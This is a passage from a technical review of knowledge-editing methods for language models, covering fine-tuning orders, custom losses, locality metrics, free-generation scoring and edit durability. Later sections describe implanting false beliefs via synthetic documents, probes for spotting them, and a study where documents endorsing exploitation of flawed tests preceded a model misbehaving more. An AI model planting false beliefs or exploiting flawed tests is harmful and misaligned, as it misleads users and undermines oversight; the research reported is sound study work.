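Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, analysed why methods with this running normalisation survive tens of thousands of edits. They split each error signal into two parts:

δ_i = μ + ζ_i

μ is the average error signal across edits, and ζ_i is specific to fact i. For example, μ might lower the scores of words like "the", which models often predict before an edit. If every edit included μ, these parts would all point the same way and add up, until the model had drifted far from where it started. Subtracting the running average removes most of μ. The remaining parts differ from fact to fact, so they interfere with each other much less.

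Ma and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that the leftover part of μ shrinks as the running average becomes more accurate. The ridge penalty keeps the expected size of each update bounded, and the expected overlap between updates for unrelated facts approaches zero. Small updates also change the model slowly, so the running statistics stay accurate for the next batch. This would explain why, surprisingly, edits in the second half of a sequence worked better when they followed the first half than when editing started in the middle.

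The proof assumes that the average error signal moves less and less as editing goes on, but bounded updates guarantee only that the movement is bounded. Ma and colleagues checked the assumption by tracking the running average, which settled. But a running average settles as it accumulates data even if the true average keeps moving, so this is weak evidence. The angle between consecutive updates to GPT-J is a more direct check. With normalisation, its cosine stayed close to zero, as the theory predicts.

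In UltraEdit's ablations, removing normalisation reduced efficacy on zsRE from 84.47% to 36.15%, averaged over three models. But the three models also averaged 36.15% before any edit, according to the scores in Ma and colleagues' paper. The edits therefore probably had no effect, because the raw error signals were too small for a step size chosen for normalised ones. A fairer test would use a larger step size. Freezing the running statistics is a more informative ablation, because efficacy then fell to 1.1%, far below that of the unedited models.

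Ma and colleagues also built an improved version, StableEdit, which makes some warm-up edits first and normalises with the full covariance of the error signals, removing correlations between entries. In Mistral 7B, it reached 78.9% efficacy on WikiBigEdit, a large set of real updates to Wikidata. It reached 77.0% without the warm-up and 75.1% without the full covariance. Warm-up edits about medicine worked about as well as warm-up edits from the test dataset.

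### Training on all the facts together

Yang and colleagues found a different fault, in the order of training. In most editing papers, fine-tuning trains on one fact until the model has learned it, then moves to the next and never returns. Yang and colleagues call this depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first. It passes over the whole dataset several times and takes a small step for each fact on each pass.

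They compared the two orders on 1,000 facts, with one fact per step. FT-M trains a single layer with the usual loss on the whole answer, and AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA. General ability is the average score on five tests, including exam questions, translation and school mathematics. The unedited Llama 3 8B averages 57.3.

| Training of Llama 3 8B | zsRE: efficacy | zsRE: generalisation | zsRE: general ability | CounterFact: efficacy | CounterFact: generalisation | CounterFact: general ability |
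|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M, depth-first | 75.3 | 67.2 | 28.3 | 80.0 | 52.6 | 29.9 |
| FT-M, breadth-first | 99.7 | 91.8 | 39.3 | 99.9 | 75.1 | 30.9 |
| AdaLoRA, depth-first | 3.8 | 3.3 | 44.8 | 8.4 | 6.1 | 49.9 |
| AdaLoRA, breadth-first | 90.5 | 69.7 | 49.9 | 96.3 | 44.1 | 39.3 |

To find the cause, Yang and colleagues divided the zsRE facts into five groups of 200 and tracked each group during FT-M training. After depth-first training, the model got 96% of the last group right but only 51% of the first, because later edits had overwritten earlier ones. With breadth-first training, all five groups improved together and ended between 97% and 99%.

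The new order helped general ability much less, and it stayed far below 57.3. Larger batches raised FT-M's general ability above AdaLoRA's, but generalisation fell somewhat. With larger batches, each step averages the gradients of many facts, which partly cancels the peculiarities of single prompts.

Yang and colleagues then chose where to train by comparing different layers and parts of layers. Nearly every part could learn the edits, so they based the choice on how well the edits generalised and how much training harmed the model's general ability. In all three models they tested, generalisation was highest in the early layers (roughly 3–8), fell in the middle layers and had a smaller peak around layers 20–25. Training a whole layer or a whole MLP generalised better than training one matrix, but harmed general ability more.

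They prioritised general ability because extra training examples can improve generalisation later. They therefore chose the down-projection of layer 22 in Llama 3 8B and layer 6 in Qwen2.5 7B, and all of layer 23 in Mistral 7B. They call the full method LocFT-BF, for localised fine-tuning with a breadth-first pipeline.

After 3,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 8B, LocFT-BF reached 99.0% efficacy and 75.8% generalisation, compared with 64.5% and 40.6% for AlphaEdit. The general ability score was almost unchanged at 57.0. On CounterFact, AlphaEdit generalised better than standard LocFT-BF (39.9% against 33.2%), but also training LocFT-BF on five prefixed copies of each prompt raised its score to 50.9%. Implementation details mattered even more, as a version of LocFT-BF in another software library, which averages the loss over tokens differently, scored 71.5% without the extra copies.

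The method also kept efficacy nearly perfect through 100,000 zsRE edits in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, although generalisation declined. RLEdit and UltraEdit lost general ability sharply after 20,000 edits. In the largest run, Yang and colleagues made 100,000 edits to Qwen2.5 72B. Efficacy was 99.8% and generalisation 57.6%, and general ability fell only from 64.8 to 62.5.

### Whether fine-tuning was only misused

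These results are strong evidence that poor implementation had held fine-tuning back, at least in efficacy and in the number of edits a model can handle. But part of the advantage over direct edits comes from a change in the task, because breadth-first training can return to every fact many times, while a sequential editor writes each batch only once.

When facts arrive one by one, Yang and colleagues suggest adding each to a stored list of past edits and training on the whole list again, or collecting new facts into small batches first. Retraining on the whole list is practical for a few thousand facts, but at the 0.27 seconds per edit they measured in Llama 3 8B, 100,000 facts would take about seven and a half hours, or a little over an hour with their faster version.

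A more serious gap is that the paper's tables include no scores for neighbouring subjects. Yang and colleagues replaced locality tests with tests of general ability, which they consider a more direct and rigorous way to measure side effects. But a model can translate German and solve arithmetic problems as well as it did before an edit and still wrongly give medicine as Robert Millikan's field.

Jeong and colleagues filled this gap when they tested LocFT-BF for their KLOD paper. They measured locality as the share of answer tokens for which the edited model's top prediction matches the original model's. This is stricter than CounterFact's usual comparison of two answers, so the scores will look low beside those from 2022. Even so, LocFT-BF did very poorly on CounterFact, where Llama 3 8B kept fewer than 2% of its original answers after 3,000 edits and Qwen2.5 7B kept only 8.1%. On zsRE, where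 the locality questions are unrelated to the edits, Llama kept 51.2% and Qwen kept 68.7%.

In Jeong and colleagues' run on CounterFact, Llama 3 8B's general ability score also fell, from 62.1 to 41.9. Yang and colleagues had found almost no loss, although they used the same code and edited the same layer, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Jeong and colleagues found no loss on zsRE.

### Losses that limit what else changes

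Better locality from the same training procedure requires a different loss. *Mitigating Heterogeneous Token Overfitting in LLM Knowledge Editing* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proposes OVERTONE, which is based on the fact that some tokens of an answer are harder to learn than others. If the new answer is "Donald Trump", the model has to learn "Donald", but it can already predict "Trump" once it has seen "Donald". The ordinary loss keeps pushing the probability of both tokens towards 100%, so the model overfits the easy token first.

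OVERTONE replaces the goal of 100% with a softer one for each token:

target distribution = λ × (the correct token) + (1 − λ) × (the model's current predictions, without unlikely tokens)

The method uses this mixture as the training target only if it gives the correct token the highest probability, and otherwise trains in the ordinary way. For example, if the correct token, "medicine", has reached 45% and "physics" is at 50%, a mixture with λ = 0.1 gives "medicine" about 53% and "physics" 47%. The model is then trained toward those probabilities instead of toward 100% for "medicine". Training on a token stops once the model's predictions are close enough to the target distribution.

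The stopping rule matters more than the name "smoothing" implies. In a test on Llama 2 7B with LoRA, the full method raised locality on zsRE from 30.4% to 87.2%. Without the stopping rule, locality reached only 41.1%. This makes sense because the target distribution depends on the model's current predictions and always gives the correct token slightly more probability than the model does. Without a stop, the target keeps moving towards certainty.

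KLOD changes the loss in a way that bears more directly on the other answers. Its loss has three parts:

L = max(0, logit(α) − logit(p)) + 0.6 D_KL(q₀ ‖ q) + 1.2 L_prompt

Here p is the probability of the correct token and logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). The first part raises p only until it reaches the threshold α, normally 0.85. In the second part, q₀ and q are the probabilities of all the other tokens before and after the edit, rescaled to add up to 1. The third part keeps the model's predictions within the prompt close to the originals.

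Suppose again that the model gives "physics" 30%, "the" 20% and "medicine" 0.1%. When "medicine" rises to 85%, the other tokens must total 15%. KLOD's second term is smallest if "physics" gets 4.5% and "the" gets 3%, keeping their original three-to-two ratio. The ordinary loss instead lowers "physics" by a larger proportion than "the", and part of that change may carry over to Millikan's prompt.

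Jeong and colleagues compared the three losses on the same 3,000 facts, layers and training order. All three had an efficacy above 99%.

| Loss | Llama 3 8B, CounterFact: generalisation | Llama 3 8B, CounterFact: locality | Qwen2.5 7B, CounterFact: generalisation | Qwen2.5 7B, CounterFact: locality | Llama 3 8B, zsRE: generalisation | Llama 3 8B, zsRE: locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (LocFT-BF) | 55.8 | 1.9 | 55.2 | 8.1 | 89.2 | 51.2 |
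| OVERTONE | 58.1 | 1.8 | 51.1 | 7.7 | 88.4 | 51.0 |
| KLOD | 47.4 | 44.8 | 68.1 | 29.5 | 86.9 | 86.5 |

KLOD improves locality in every case, and it kept Llama 3 8B's general ability at 60.8 on CounterFact. Generalisation falls by eight points in that model but improves in Qwen2.5 7B. With KLOD, more than half of the predictions on CounterFact's locality prompts still change. Locality was still better with KLOD after 150,000 zsRE edits, at about 60% compared with 30% for LocFT-BF.

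OVERTONE makes almost no difference here. Only 1.3% of the target answers in CounterFact have more than one token, so there is little unevenness to correct, but OVERTONE doesn't help on zsRE either, where 77% of the answers have several tokens. Jeong and colleagues had to write their own version of the method and did not tune it, so the comparison may understate what it can do.

Most of KLOD's gain comes from preserving the other tokens' probabilities rather than from stopping early. On CounterFact with Llama 3 8B, the early-stopping threshold alone raised locality only from 1.9% to 2.0%. Adding the term that preserves the other probabilities raised it to 41.3%. When Jeong and colleagues applied that term to the target token as well, so that it worked against the edit, locality was 32.9%.

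The threshold does matter once the other terms are in place. Raising α from 0.85 to almost 1 increased generalisation from 47.4% to 62.4% and lowered locality from 44.8% to 19.5%. At that setting, KLOD beat LocFT-BF on both scores, so it does more than trade locality for generalisation.

Jeong and colleagues found that with the threshold alone, 98% of the predictions on locality prompts changed. 19% switched to the edit's target answer and 79% to other tokens. So after thousands of edits, editing mostly disturbs the model's answers in general, and less often spreads "medicine" from Curie to Millikan. That fits the success of a term that protects all the other answers.

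### A single isolated fact

These repairs work best when there are many facts to edit, and some do nothing for a single fact. With only one fact, depth-first and breadth-first training are the same procedure, and every batch has size one. UltraEdit's first running average comes from the first batch, so if that batch is one fact with a one-token answer, subtracting the average leaves zero. According to its formulas, the weights would not change unless UltraEdit had processed other edits first.

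OVERTONE has the best evidence for single edits, because Liu and colleagues tested it on one fact at a time. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B. "Reasoning" is accuracy on questions whose answers follow from the new fact, such as who the first lady is after a change of president. The second dataset consists of false facts based on Wikidata.

| Single edits to Llama 3 8B | zsRE: generalisation | zsRE: reasoning | zsRE: locality | False facts: reasoning | False facts: locality |
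|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 97.9 | 58.1 | 95.9 | 58.0 | 42.9 |
| FT-M | 99.8 | 40.4 | 79.4 | 72.6 | 31.5 |
| FT-M with OVERTONE | 99.8 | 48.6 | 94.8 | 73.5 | 58.3 |
| LoRA | 100.0 | 26.6 | 38.9 | 71.1 | 9.0 |
| LoRA with OVERTONE | 98.5 | 51.6 | 93.1 | 72.8 | 57.5 |

On the false facts, fine-tuning with OVERTONE beats ROME on both locality and reasoning. On zsRE, it nearly matches ROME on locality but does worse on reasoning. These results suggest that fine-tuning is not always the worse choice for changing one fact. But even with OVERTONE, its locality score on the false facts is only 58.3%, so the edits still damage a lot of unrelated knowledge.

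OVERTONE also doesn't supply the information that a single example lacks. It limits how strongly training pushes the model toward the new answer, but doesn't control which features of the prompt that answer comes to depend on. KLOD's preservation terms have the same limitation because they apply only to positions in the edit prompt and its answer. They preserve the relative probabilities of the model's other predictions about Curie, so any benefit for predictions about Millikan is indirect.

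The similar facts that Gangadhar and Stratos added in their single-edit test do supply that information, but their method still performed worse than ROME on CounterFact. Their method also needs a collection of suitable facts, and someone has to decide which of them should stay the same. ROME gets a cruder form of this information from its sample of Wikipedia keys.

Jeong and colleagues trained on at least 500 facts at a time, so it is unclear whether KLOD's loss would close the gap when editing a single fact. A useful experiment would apply the loss to single CounterFact edits, with and without the similar facts, and compare the results with ROME's on the same neighbouring subjects.

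## What edited models do outside the standard tests

Most papers on model editing score an edited model without checking the full answer it would write for a user. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) scored the same edits both ways. Averaged over several editing methods and three models, efficacy on zsRE was 96% with the usual scoring and 44% when the model had to write the whole answer itself.

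### Free generation instead of teacher forcing

The usual scoring on zsRE uses teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens as it predicts each token of the answer. A model that gets the first token of "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" wrong can still get credit for the rest. Scoring also stops at the length of the correct answer, so anything the model would have added doesn't count. CounterFact's comparison of two probabilities is even further from normal use, since the model generates no text.

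In the stricter test, the prompt begins with a task instruction, the model writes until a natural end point such as a full stop or line break, and another language model judges the whole answer. Yang and colleagues used the two standard datasets and QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions they drew from three common question-answering tests. The table shows efficacy in Llama 3 8B after single edits. "Usual" means the share of matching tokens under teacher forcing, including for CounterFact. "Fine-tuning" means training one layer on the whole answer.

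| Edit to Llama 3 8B | zsRE: usual | zsRE: strict | CounterFact: usual | CounterFact: strict | QAEdit: usual | QAEdit: strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 70.6 | 100.0 | 91.6 | 100.0 | 56.0 |
| ROME | 99.6 | 82.0 | 99.9 | 87.7 | 98.7 | 69.1 |
| MEMIT | 98.2 | 80.3 | 99.8 | 88.2 | 96.7 | 64.9 |

Fine-tuning looks perfect under the usual scoring but does worst on two of the three datasets under strict scoring. The order changes in Llama 2 7B, where fine-tuning trailed ROME on zsRE (56.2% against 74.1%) but was slightly ahead on the other two datasets. Strict scoring therefore lowers the scores of both kinds of edit without consistently favouring either.

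To find the cause, Yang and colleagues changed one part of the scoring at a time on 3,000 QAEdit questions. When the prompt was just the edited question, replacing teacher forcing with free generation left fine-tuning's score unchanged and lowered ROME's by about two points. When a task instruction came before the question, the same change lowered fine-tuning's score by 14 points and ROME's by 8. Scores fell much further when the answers were no longer cut to the right length. With just the question as the prompt, the judge accepted 100% of the fine-tuned model's answers when the program cut them to that length, but 20% when the model stopped by itself. For ROME, the figures were 95% and 48%.

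The extra text often repeated or contradicted the answer. One edited model correctly began an answer about April Fools' Day with "April 1st", then wrote that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. Rambling after a correct answer is a different fault from lacking the fact, and it probably happens because the edit trains the model to produce the answer but not to stop there. With a task instruction before the prompt, stopping was easier and the two methods scored similarly, with fine-tuning at 53% and ROME at 56%.

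The contrast was sharper after 1,000 QAEdit edits made one at a time. Under strict scoring, fine-tuning kept an average of 40.5% of the edits across the three models, while ROME and MEMIT kept at most 0.2%. But the fine-tuned models scored only 7%, 20% and 0.4% on locality, so they had lost most of their other answers. MEMIT did best when it inserted all the facts in one batch rather than one at a time, but even then its efficacy for 1,000 facts stayed below 30%.

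### Locality prompts that mention the edited subject

CounterFact's prompts about neighbouring subjects never mention the edited subject. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023), Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-2 medium so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. Mentioning the Louvre then made the model give "Rome" as Barack Obama's birthplace, and made related words such as "Vatican" more likely.

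CounterFact+, a harder version of the test, puts the edited statement in front of each locality prompt. For example, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" comes before "The native language of Montesquieu is", where the answer should still be French. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the correct answer has a higher probability than the edit's target answer.

| Edit | GPT-2 XL: CounterFact | GPT-2 XL: CounterFact+ | GPT-J: CounterFact | GPT-J: CounterFact+ |
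|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 52 | 83 | 63 |
| Norm-bounded fine-tuning | 71 | 38 | 79 | 54 |
| ROME | 76 | 14 | 79 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 77 | 32 | 82 | 40 |

Some of the fall is unrelated to editing, because even an unedited model tends to repeat a word it has just read. Compared with the unedited model on the same prompts, norm-bounded fine-tuning loses 14 points in GPT-2 XL and 9 in GPT-J, while ROME loses 38 and 30. ROME's larger loss fits the way it works, because the name "Danielle Darrieux" triggers the edit and attention can then carry the new value to the end of the prompt, even though the question there is about Montesquieu.

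The result favors fine-tuning less than it appears to. As on EVOKE, norm-bounded fine-tuning puts less new information into the model, so less can spread. Plain fine-tuning also did much worse than ROME on EVOKE's distraction prompts, which have the same form.

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also used KL divergence to compare the full set of next-token probabilities before and after the edit. In GPT-2 XL, ROME changed these probabilities about a fifth as much as norm-bounded fine-tuning did on ordinary locality prompts, but about three and a half times as much when the edited statement came before the prompt.

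### Comparing the model with itself

Liu, Xu and colleagues (January 2026) criticised both standard locality scores in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* for relying on a reference answer. The model may never have learned that answer, or may word it differently, as with "MIT" for "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". It may also predict parts of the answer without using the question, since "Institute of Technology" is a likely continuation of "Massachusetts" in any context.

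When an unedited Llama 3 8B Instruct was given 2,000 of zsRE's locality questions, a judge model rated only 33% of its responses as agreeing with the reference answer. Even on the questions where they agreed, the model's top predictions matched the complete reference string just 0.5% of the time. Under teacher forcing, its predictions matched 40.6% of the tokens on those questions and 37.6% on the rest. Because the token score is so similar in both cases, it is a poor measure of whether an edit erased a fact.

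CounterFact has the opposite weakness. It compares only two answers, so it misses any change towards a third. Such changes can be common. After Jeong and colleagues made 3,000 fine-tuning edits, most of the altered predictions had changed to tokens other than the edit's target.

Liu and colleagues propose dropping the reference answer and measuring how far the edit moves the model's own predictions at the end of each question q:

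D_KL( P_before(· | q) ‖ P_after(· | q) )

They also propose measures based on how tokens rank, which responded more strongly than the standard scores to changes in the penalty that direct edits use to protect other facts. De Cao and colleagues argued for the same principle in 2021, and Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues had already used the KL divergence. It has its own limitation, since a model that switches from "Massachusetts" to "MIT" has changed its prediction without losing a fact.

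### Edits that work in one direction and for one name

An edit can leave unrelated facts unchanged and still fail to carry over to other statements of the edited fact. Informal tests of ROME on GPT models show two ways this happens.

Whether an edited model gives the new fact can depend on the direction and wording of the prompt. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a model writes about the tower as though it stood there. But if the prompt is about Rome and doesn't name the tower, the model writes about the Colosseum, and some prompts about Paris still bring up the Eiffel Tower. After an edit that makes English the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, the model gives the new answer when the prompt names her, but still answers French when the prompt identifies her by one of her films. An edit to where "cheese" comes from didn't change the answer for the French word "fromage",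 although it sometimes changed the answer for cheddar.

ROME's formula explains much of this, because the edit mainly affects keys that resemble the one at the end of the subject's name. A description of the same person uses different tokens, so it usually produces different keys. Averaging the key over random prefixes doesn't help, because the prefixes change only the text before the name.

Fine-tuning on a single prompt should have a similar problem, because its loss covers only one name and one direction. But a training set can include many names, descriptions and directions, which is much harder to do with a single key and value.

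### Implanting a fact with synthetic documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning takes this to an extreme. A language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the new fact as true, and the model to be edited then trains on them by ordinary next-token prediction. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this method with prompting and AlphaEdit. They used 24 false facts of four kinds:

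- events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS in January 2025;
- plausible earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to LIV Golf in 2022;
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane;
- blatant errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

The researchers implanted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, starting from a description several paragraphs long of a world where that fact was true. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 system prompts and kept the most convincing one. For AlphaEdit, they split the description into short claims and edited each one into the model. For synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained a LoRA adapter on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

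Under one definition, a model "believes" a fact if it uses the fact in related tasks, defends it when challenged and represents it internally the way it represents true statements. These criteria concern only behaviour and internal structure, so they can be applied without deciding whether models have beliefs in the human sense.

### Related questions, challenges and probes

One of the false facts was that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. To test whether models would apply it, Slocum and colleagues asked them for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted models and models trained on documents generally gave responses that fitted the false fact, though blatantly false facts carried over less well to practical tasks. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not give responses that fitted the false fact, and AlphaEdit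 often implanted one aspect of a fact without the rest.

When challenged, models given a false fact in a prompt often gave it up, while models trained on documents asserting it usually kept it. In one test, the system prompt warned the model that it had recently trained on something false and asked it to reason from first principles. In another, the model had to find the error in a text that asserted the false fact. In a third, a second model argued against the fact over four turns, and the document-trained models sometimes tried to persuade it. More reasoning made little difference. When a Qwen3 32B model with implanted facts wrote up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning, it switched sides partway through in at most about 10% of cases.

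The exception was blatantly false claims. A model trained to accept the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

For the internal test, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's activations, then applied it to the implanted facts. After prompting or document training, the probe usually labelled the false version of a fact true and the true version false, except for the most blatantly false ones. Passing this test is weak evidence of lasting change, because prompted models passed it and still abandoned the implanted facts when challenged.

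In a harder test, the researchers looked for any direction in Llama 3.1 8B's activations that could separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts, included 20 more that they had not implanted, and trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics before testing it on the remaining one. The probes caught most of the falsehoods, but among those implanted by training on synthetic documents, they missed all the ones about events after the training cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. Detecting a falsehood doesn't show that the model treats it as false, because the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and a probe might pick up that difference.

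False facts are hard to implant mainly when the original model gave them a low probability. That probability explained around 60% of the variation in success on most measures. More varied training documents can partly overcome this difficulty. For one blatantly false fact, the success rate on open-ended questions was 80% after training on 40,000 different documents, but 50% after the same number of training steps on 2,000 repeated documents.

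AlphaEdit's poor results don't apply directly to a simple edit of Pierre Curie's field, because the method needs a short subject and a short object, and many of the claims didn't fit that format. For example, "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't specify which amendment. Adding that context makes the sentence longer, and the key then includes information about the surrounding words as well as the subject. Giving AlphaEdit several rewrites of each claim didn't consistently improve its results.

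### Why varied documents change the objective

Synthetic document fine-tuning is still gradient descent on a next-token loss. The difference lies in what the loss covers:

L = −Σ_d Σ_t log P(d_t | d_1, …, d_(t−1))

Here d runs over the documents and t over the tokens in each one. Ordinary editing uses one short prompt and one answer, so a model can reduce the loss by linking "medicine" to the last few words of the prompt. With 40,000 documents, the model has to use the false baking temperature to predict text in recipes, equipment manuals and news stories. Linking the temperature to one wording lowers the loss on only a few of these documents, while making the fact available in many contexts lowers it on almost all of them.

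The documents also train the model on some of what the tests measure. For example, an article that explains how hotter ovens wear out sooner trains the model directly to draw that conclusion. Other documents may mention the object before the subject, which trains the reverse direction. The web pages add a loss on unrelated text, which discourages weight changes that would worsen the model's predictions there. For the down-projection, a ten-token prompt supplies ten keys, while these documents supply about 20 million, so far fewer weight changes can achieve a low loss.

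An ablation by Slocum and colleagues supports this account. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. At the lowest setting, all the documents were paraphrases of the same description. Training on paraphrases worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but varied documents did much better on tests that required the model to use the fact. Paraphrasing can teach a model to recall a fact in many wordings without teaching it what follows from the fact.

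How trustworthy the documents looked mattered surprisingly little. Even a notice at the top saying the document was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false weakened belief only in the blatantly false facts. Whether the documents matched the description and stated the fact clearly mattered more.

### The side effects of document training

The method usually began to work somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and generating the full set with Claude Haiku 3.5 cost about $80, which is a lot for one fact.

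Document training also causes a form of spill-over, in which a model brings up the new fact where it isn't relevant. After training on documents about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, a model could mention the drug in advice about careers in healthcare policy. Slocum and colleagues reduced this by adding the web pages and by starting every synthetic document with a fixed tag that was excluded from the loss. The model then learned to associate the topic with the tag, though it still raised the topic somewhat more often than the original model.

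Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, asked versions of Qwen3 8B whether various things were real or fictional, including invented names such as the "Ondari River". Models trained on documents about one false fact had become worse at telling the two apart, although their scores on three tests of general ability hadn't changed. The paper's alternative is to train a single model on documents about thousands of facts, with each document's fact stated in the prompt, so that the model will later accept new facts from a prompt. This largely preserved the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones, but the model abandoned the facts more easily when a user pushed back.

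Passing such tests also doesn't guarantee that a fact will influence later learning. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a model on documents that presented exploiting flawed tests as acceptable. They hoped that later training the model to exploit them would then not make it misbehave more widely. The model endorsed the idea even when challenged, but after the later training it misbehaved more than a model that had not been trained on the documents.

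### Background stories

Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, use less text and train more directly on reasoning. Suppose the new fact is that Robert Sterling is the chief executive of McDonald's. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model writes a short story that explains the change and connects it to existing facts.
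2. The unedited model writes questions that need the new fact as an intermediate step, such as what slogan the company led by Robert Sterling uses.
3. The unedited model answers these questions with the story in its prompt, and a copy learns to give the same answers, usually without the story.

The third step, called context distillation, minimises

D_KL( P_teacher(r | c, q) ‖ P_student(r | q) )

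where c is the story, q the question and r the response. Learn the Inference, the remedy for overfitting in direct edits, uses the same idea on a smaller scale. The example question also names the new chief executive instead of the company, so it trains the model to use the fact in the reverse direction.

Gao and colleagues tested Qwen3 32B on realistic updates involving fictional people and on false facts that were often implausible. The table shows results when the model reasons step by step before answering. "Edit" is accuracy on questions about the new fact, and "multi-step" is accuracy on questions that require reasoning from it. The unedited model scores about 97% on locality.

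| Method | Realistic: edit | Realistic: locality | Realistic: multi-step | False: edit | False: locality | False: multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 5.3 | 88.6 | 0.9 | 24.7 | 75.2 | 7.4 |
| MEMIT | 9.6 | 83.8 | 1.4 | 28.9 | 80.7 | 11.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 17.5 | 92.1 | 3.6 | 35.5 | 80.5 | 14.2 |
| Fine-tuning on paraphrased questions | 96.5 | 90.1 | 83.5 | 99.3 | 68.9 | 27.1 |
| Stories, direct questions, answers only | 98.2 | 95.2 | 92.0 | 75.5 | 80.7 | 41.8 |
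| Stories, direct questions, with reasoning | 100.0 | 85.5 | 44.4 | 99.4 | 70.8 | 60.8 |
| Stories, multi-step questions, answers only | 98.2 | 95.4 | 94.4 | 72.3 | 91.9 | 43.6 |
| Stories, multi-step questions, with reasoning | 100.0 | 92.2 | 89.8 | 97.9 | 87.1 | 83.0 |

Direct edits work much less often when the model reasons before answering. AlphaEdit's edits worked on 63% of reworded questions about the realistic updates without reasoning, but only 14% with it. A direct edit makes the target answer likely immediately after the question, but a reasoning model writes a long passage before it answers. ROME did much better in the earlier chat test on Qwen3.5 9B, perhaps because Gao and colleagues inserted all the facts into the same model.

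On realistic updates, even ordinary fine-tuning on paraphrased questions did far better than the direct edits. It scored 83.5% on multi-step questions, so the full method's gain over it was fairly small. Adding multi-step questions to the story training raised the score by only about two points. The added questions helped much more on the implausible facts, and also when a question needed two or three new facts, where they raised accuracy from 84% to 99%. Part of this gain comes from practising the kind of question used in the test, though the method did about as well on question forms it hadn't trained on.

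The implausible facts resemble the blatant errors in *Believe It or Not*. In one case, the model generated the edited fact that Harry Kendall Thaw was married to Vishal Bhardwaj, then labeled it fictional in its reasoning and returned to its old answer. Training on complete reasoning passages helped the model keep the new fact. For realistic updates, this training did some harm because the model sometimes copied irrelevant steps from the passages.

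When Gao and colleagues replaced the story with a bare statement of the fact, both recall and multi-step accuracy fell substantially. This is probably because, in the training data, the unedited model often responded to the bare statement by remarking that the user wanted it to accept something that conflicted with real-world knowledge. The copy then learned to treat the fact as an assumption for a particular question.

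### Edits after further training

People often fine-tune a model for a new task after correcting its facts. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) tested whether direct edits survive this. They edited several models, then trained them on 170,000 commonsense questions unrelated to the edits. The table shows efficacy on zsRE for models with 10,000 edits.

| Edited model | Before training | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
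|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 96.6 | 66.5 | 89.4 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 89.8 | 50.0 | 74.6 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 62.6 | 20.3 | 63.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 62.3 | 25.8 | 22.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 48.6 | 48.6 | 14.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 84.3 | 46.0 | 24.4 |

AlphaEdit loses more than MEMIT in five of the six comparisons. MEMIT's edits in Llama 2 were stable under LoRA, but only about half of them had worked in the first place, and those may have been the easiest. Smaller sets of edits usually survived better. With 100 AlphaEdit edits in GPT-J, LoRA lowered efficacy only from 99.3% to 84.7%.

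Full fine-tuning had little effect on MEMIT's edits in the two GPT models but erased most edits in Llama 2. All three models also learned the commonsense tasks less well with full fine-tuning than with LoRA, so the full fine-tuning settings may have been poor, and the losses in Llama 2 may partly reflect general damage to the model.

When further training erases an edit, the model doesn't necessarily return to the old fact. One edit changed a model's answer about where the engraver Laurent Cars worked from Paris to Philadelphia. After further training, the model answered "London". Cheng and colleagues also found that further training moved the models' activations in directions almost at right angles to those of the edits, so it seems to disrupt the edits without specifically reversing them.

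Later fine-tuning can weaken an edit even if the edited weights stay the same. Training an earlier layer changes the key that reaches the edited layer, so that layer returns only part of the stored value. Training a later layer can change how the model uses that value. When Cheng and colleagues trained only the layers that AlphaEdit had not edited in Llama 2, efficacy after 1,000 CounterFact edits fell from 100% to 60%. Which layers to train to protect an edit is less clear, because training all the layers left efficacy at 91% in that comparison, but the paper's main results give 52–57% for what appears to be the same setup.

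Cheng and colleagues did not test edits made by ordinary fine-tuning, so there is no direct comparison of how long the two kinds last. Fine-tuned edits can fade too, as they did in depth-first training. That was a harsher test in one respect, because every later step changed the same layer to store another fact of the same kind.
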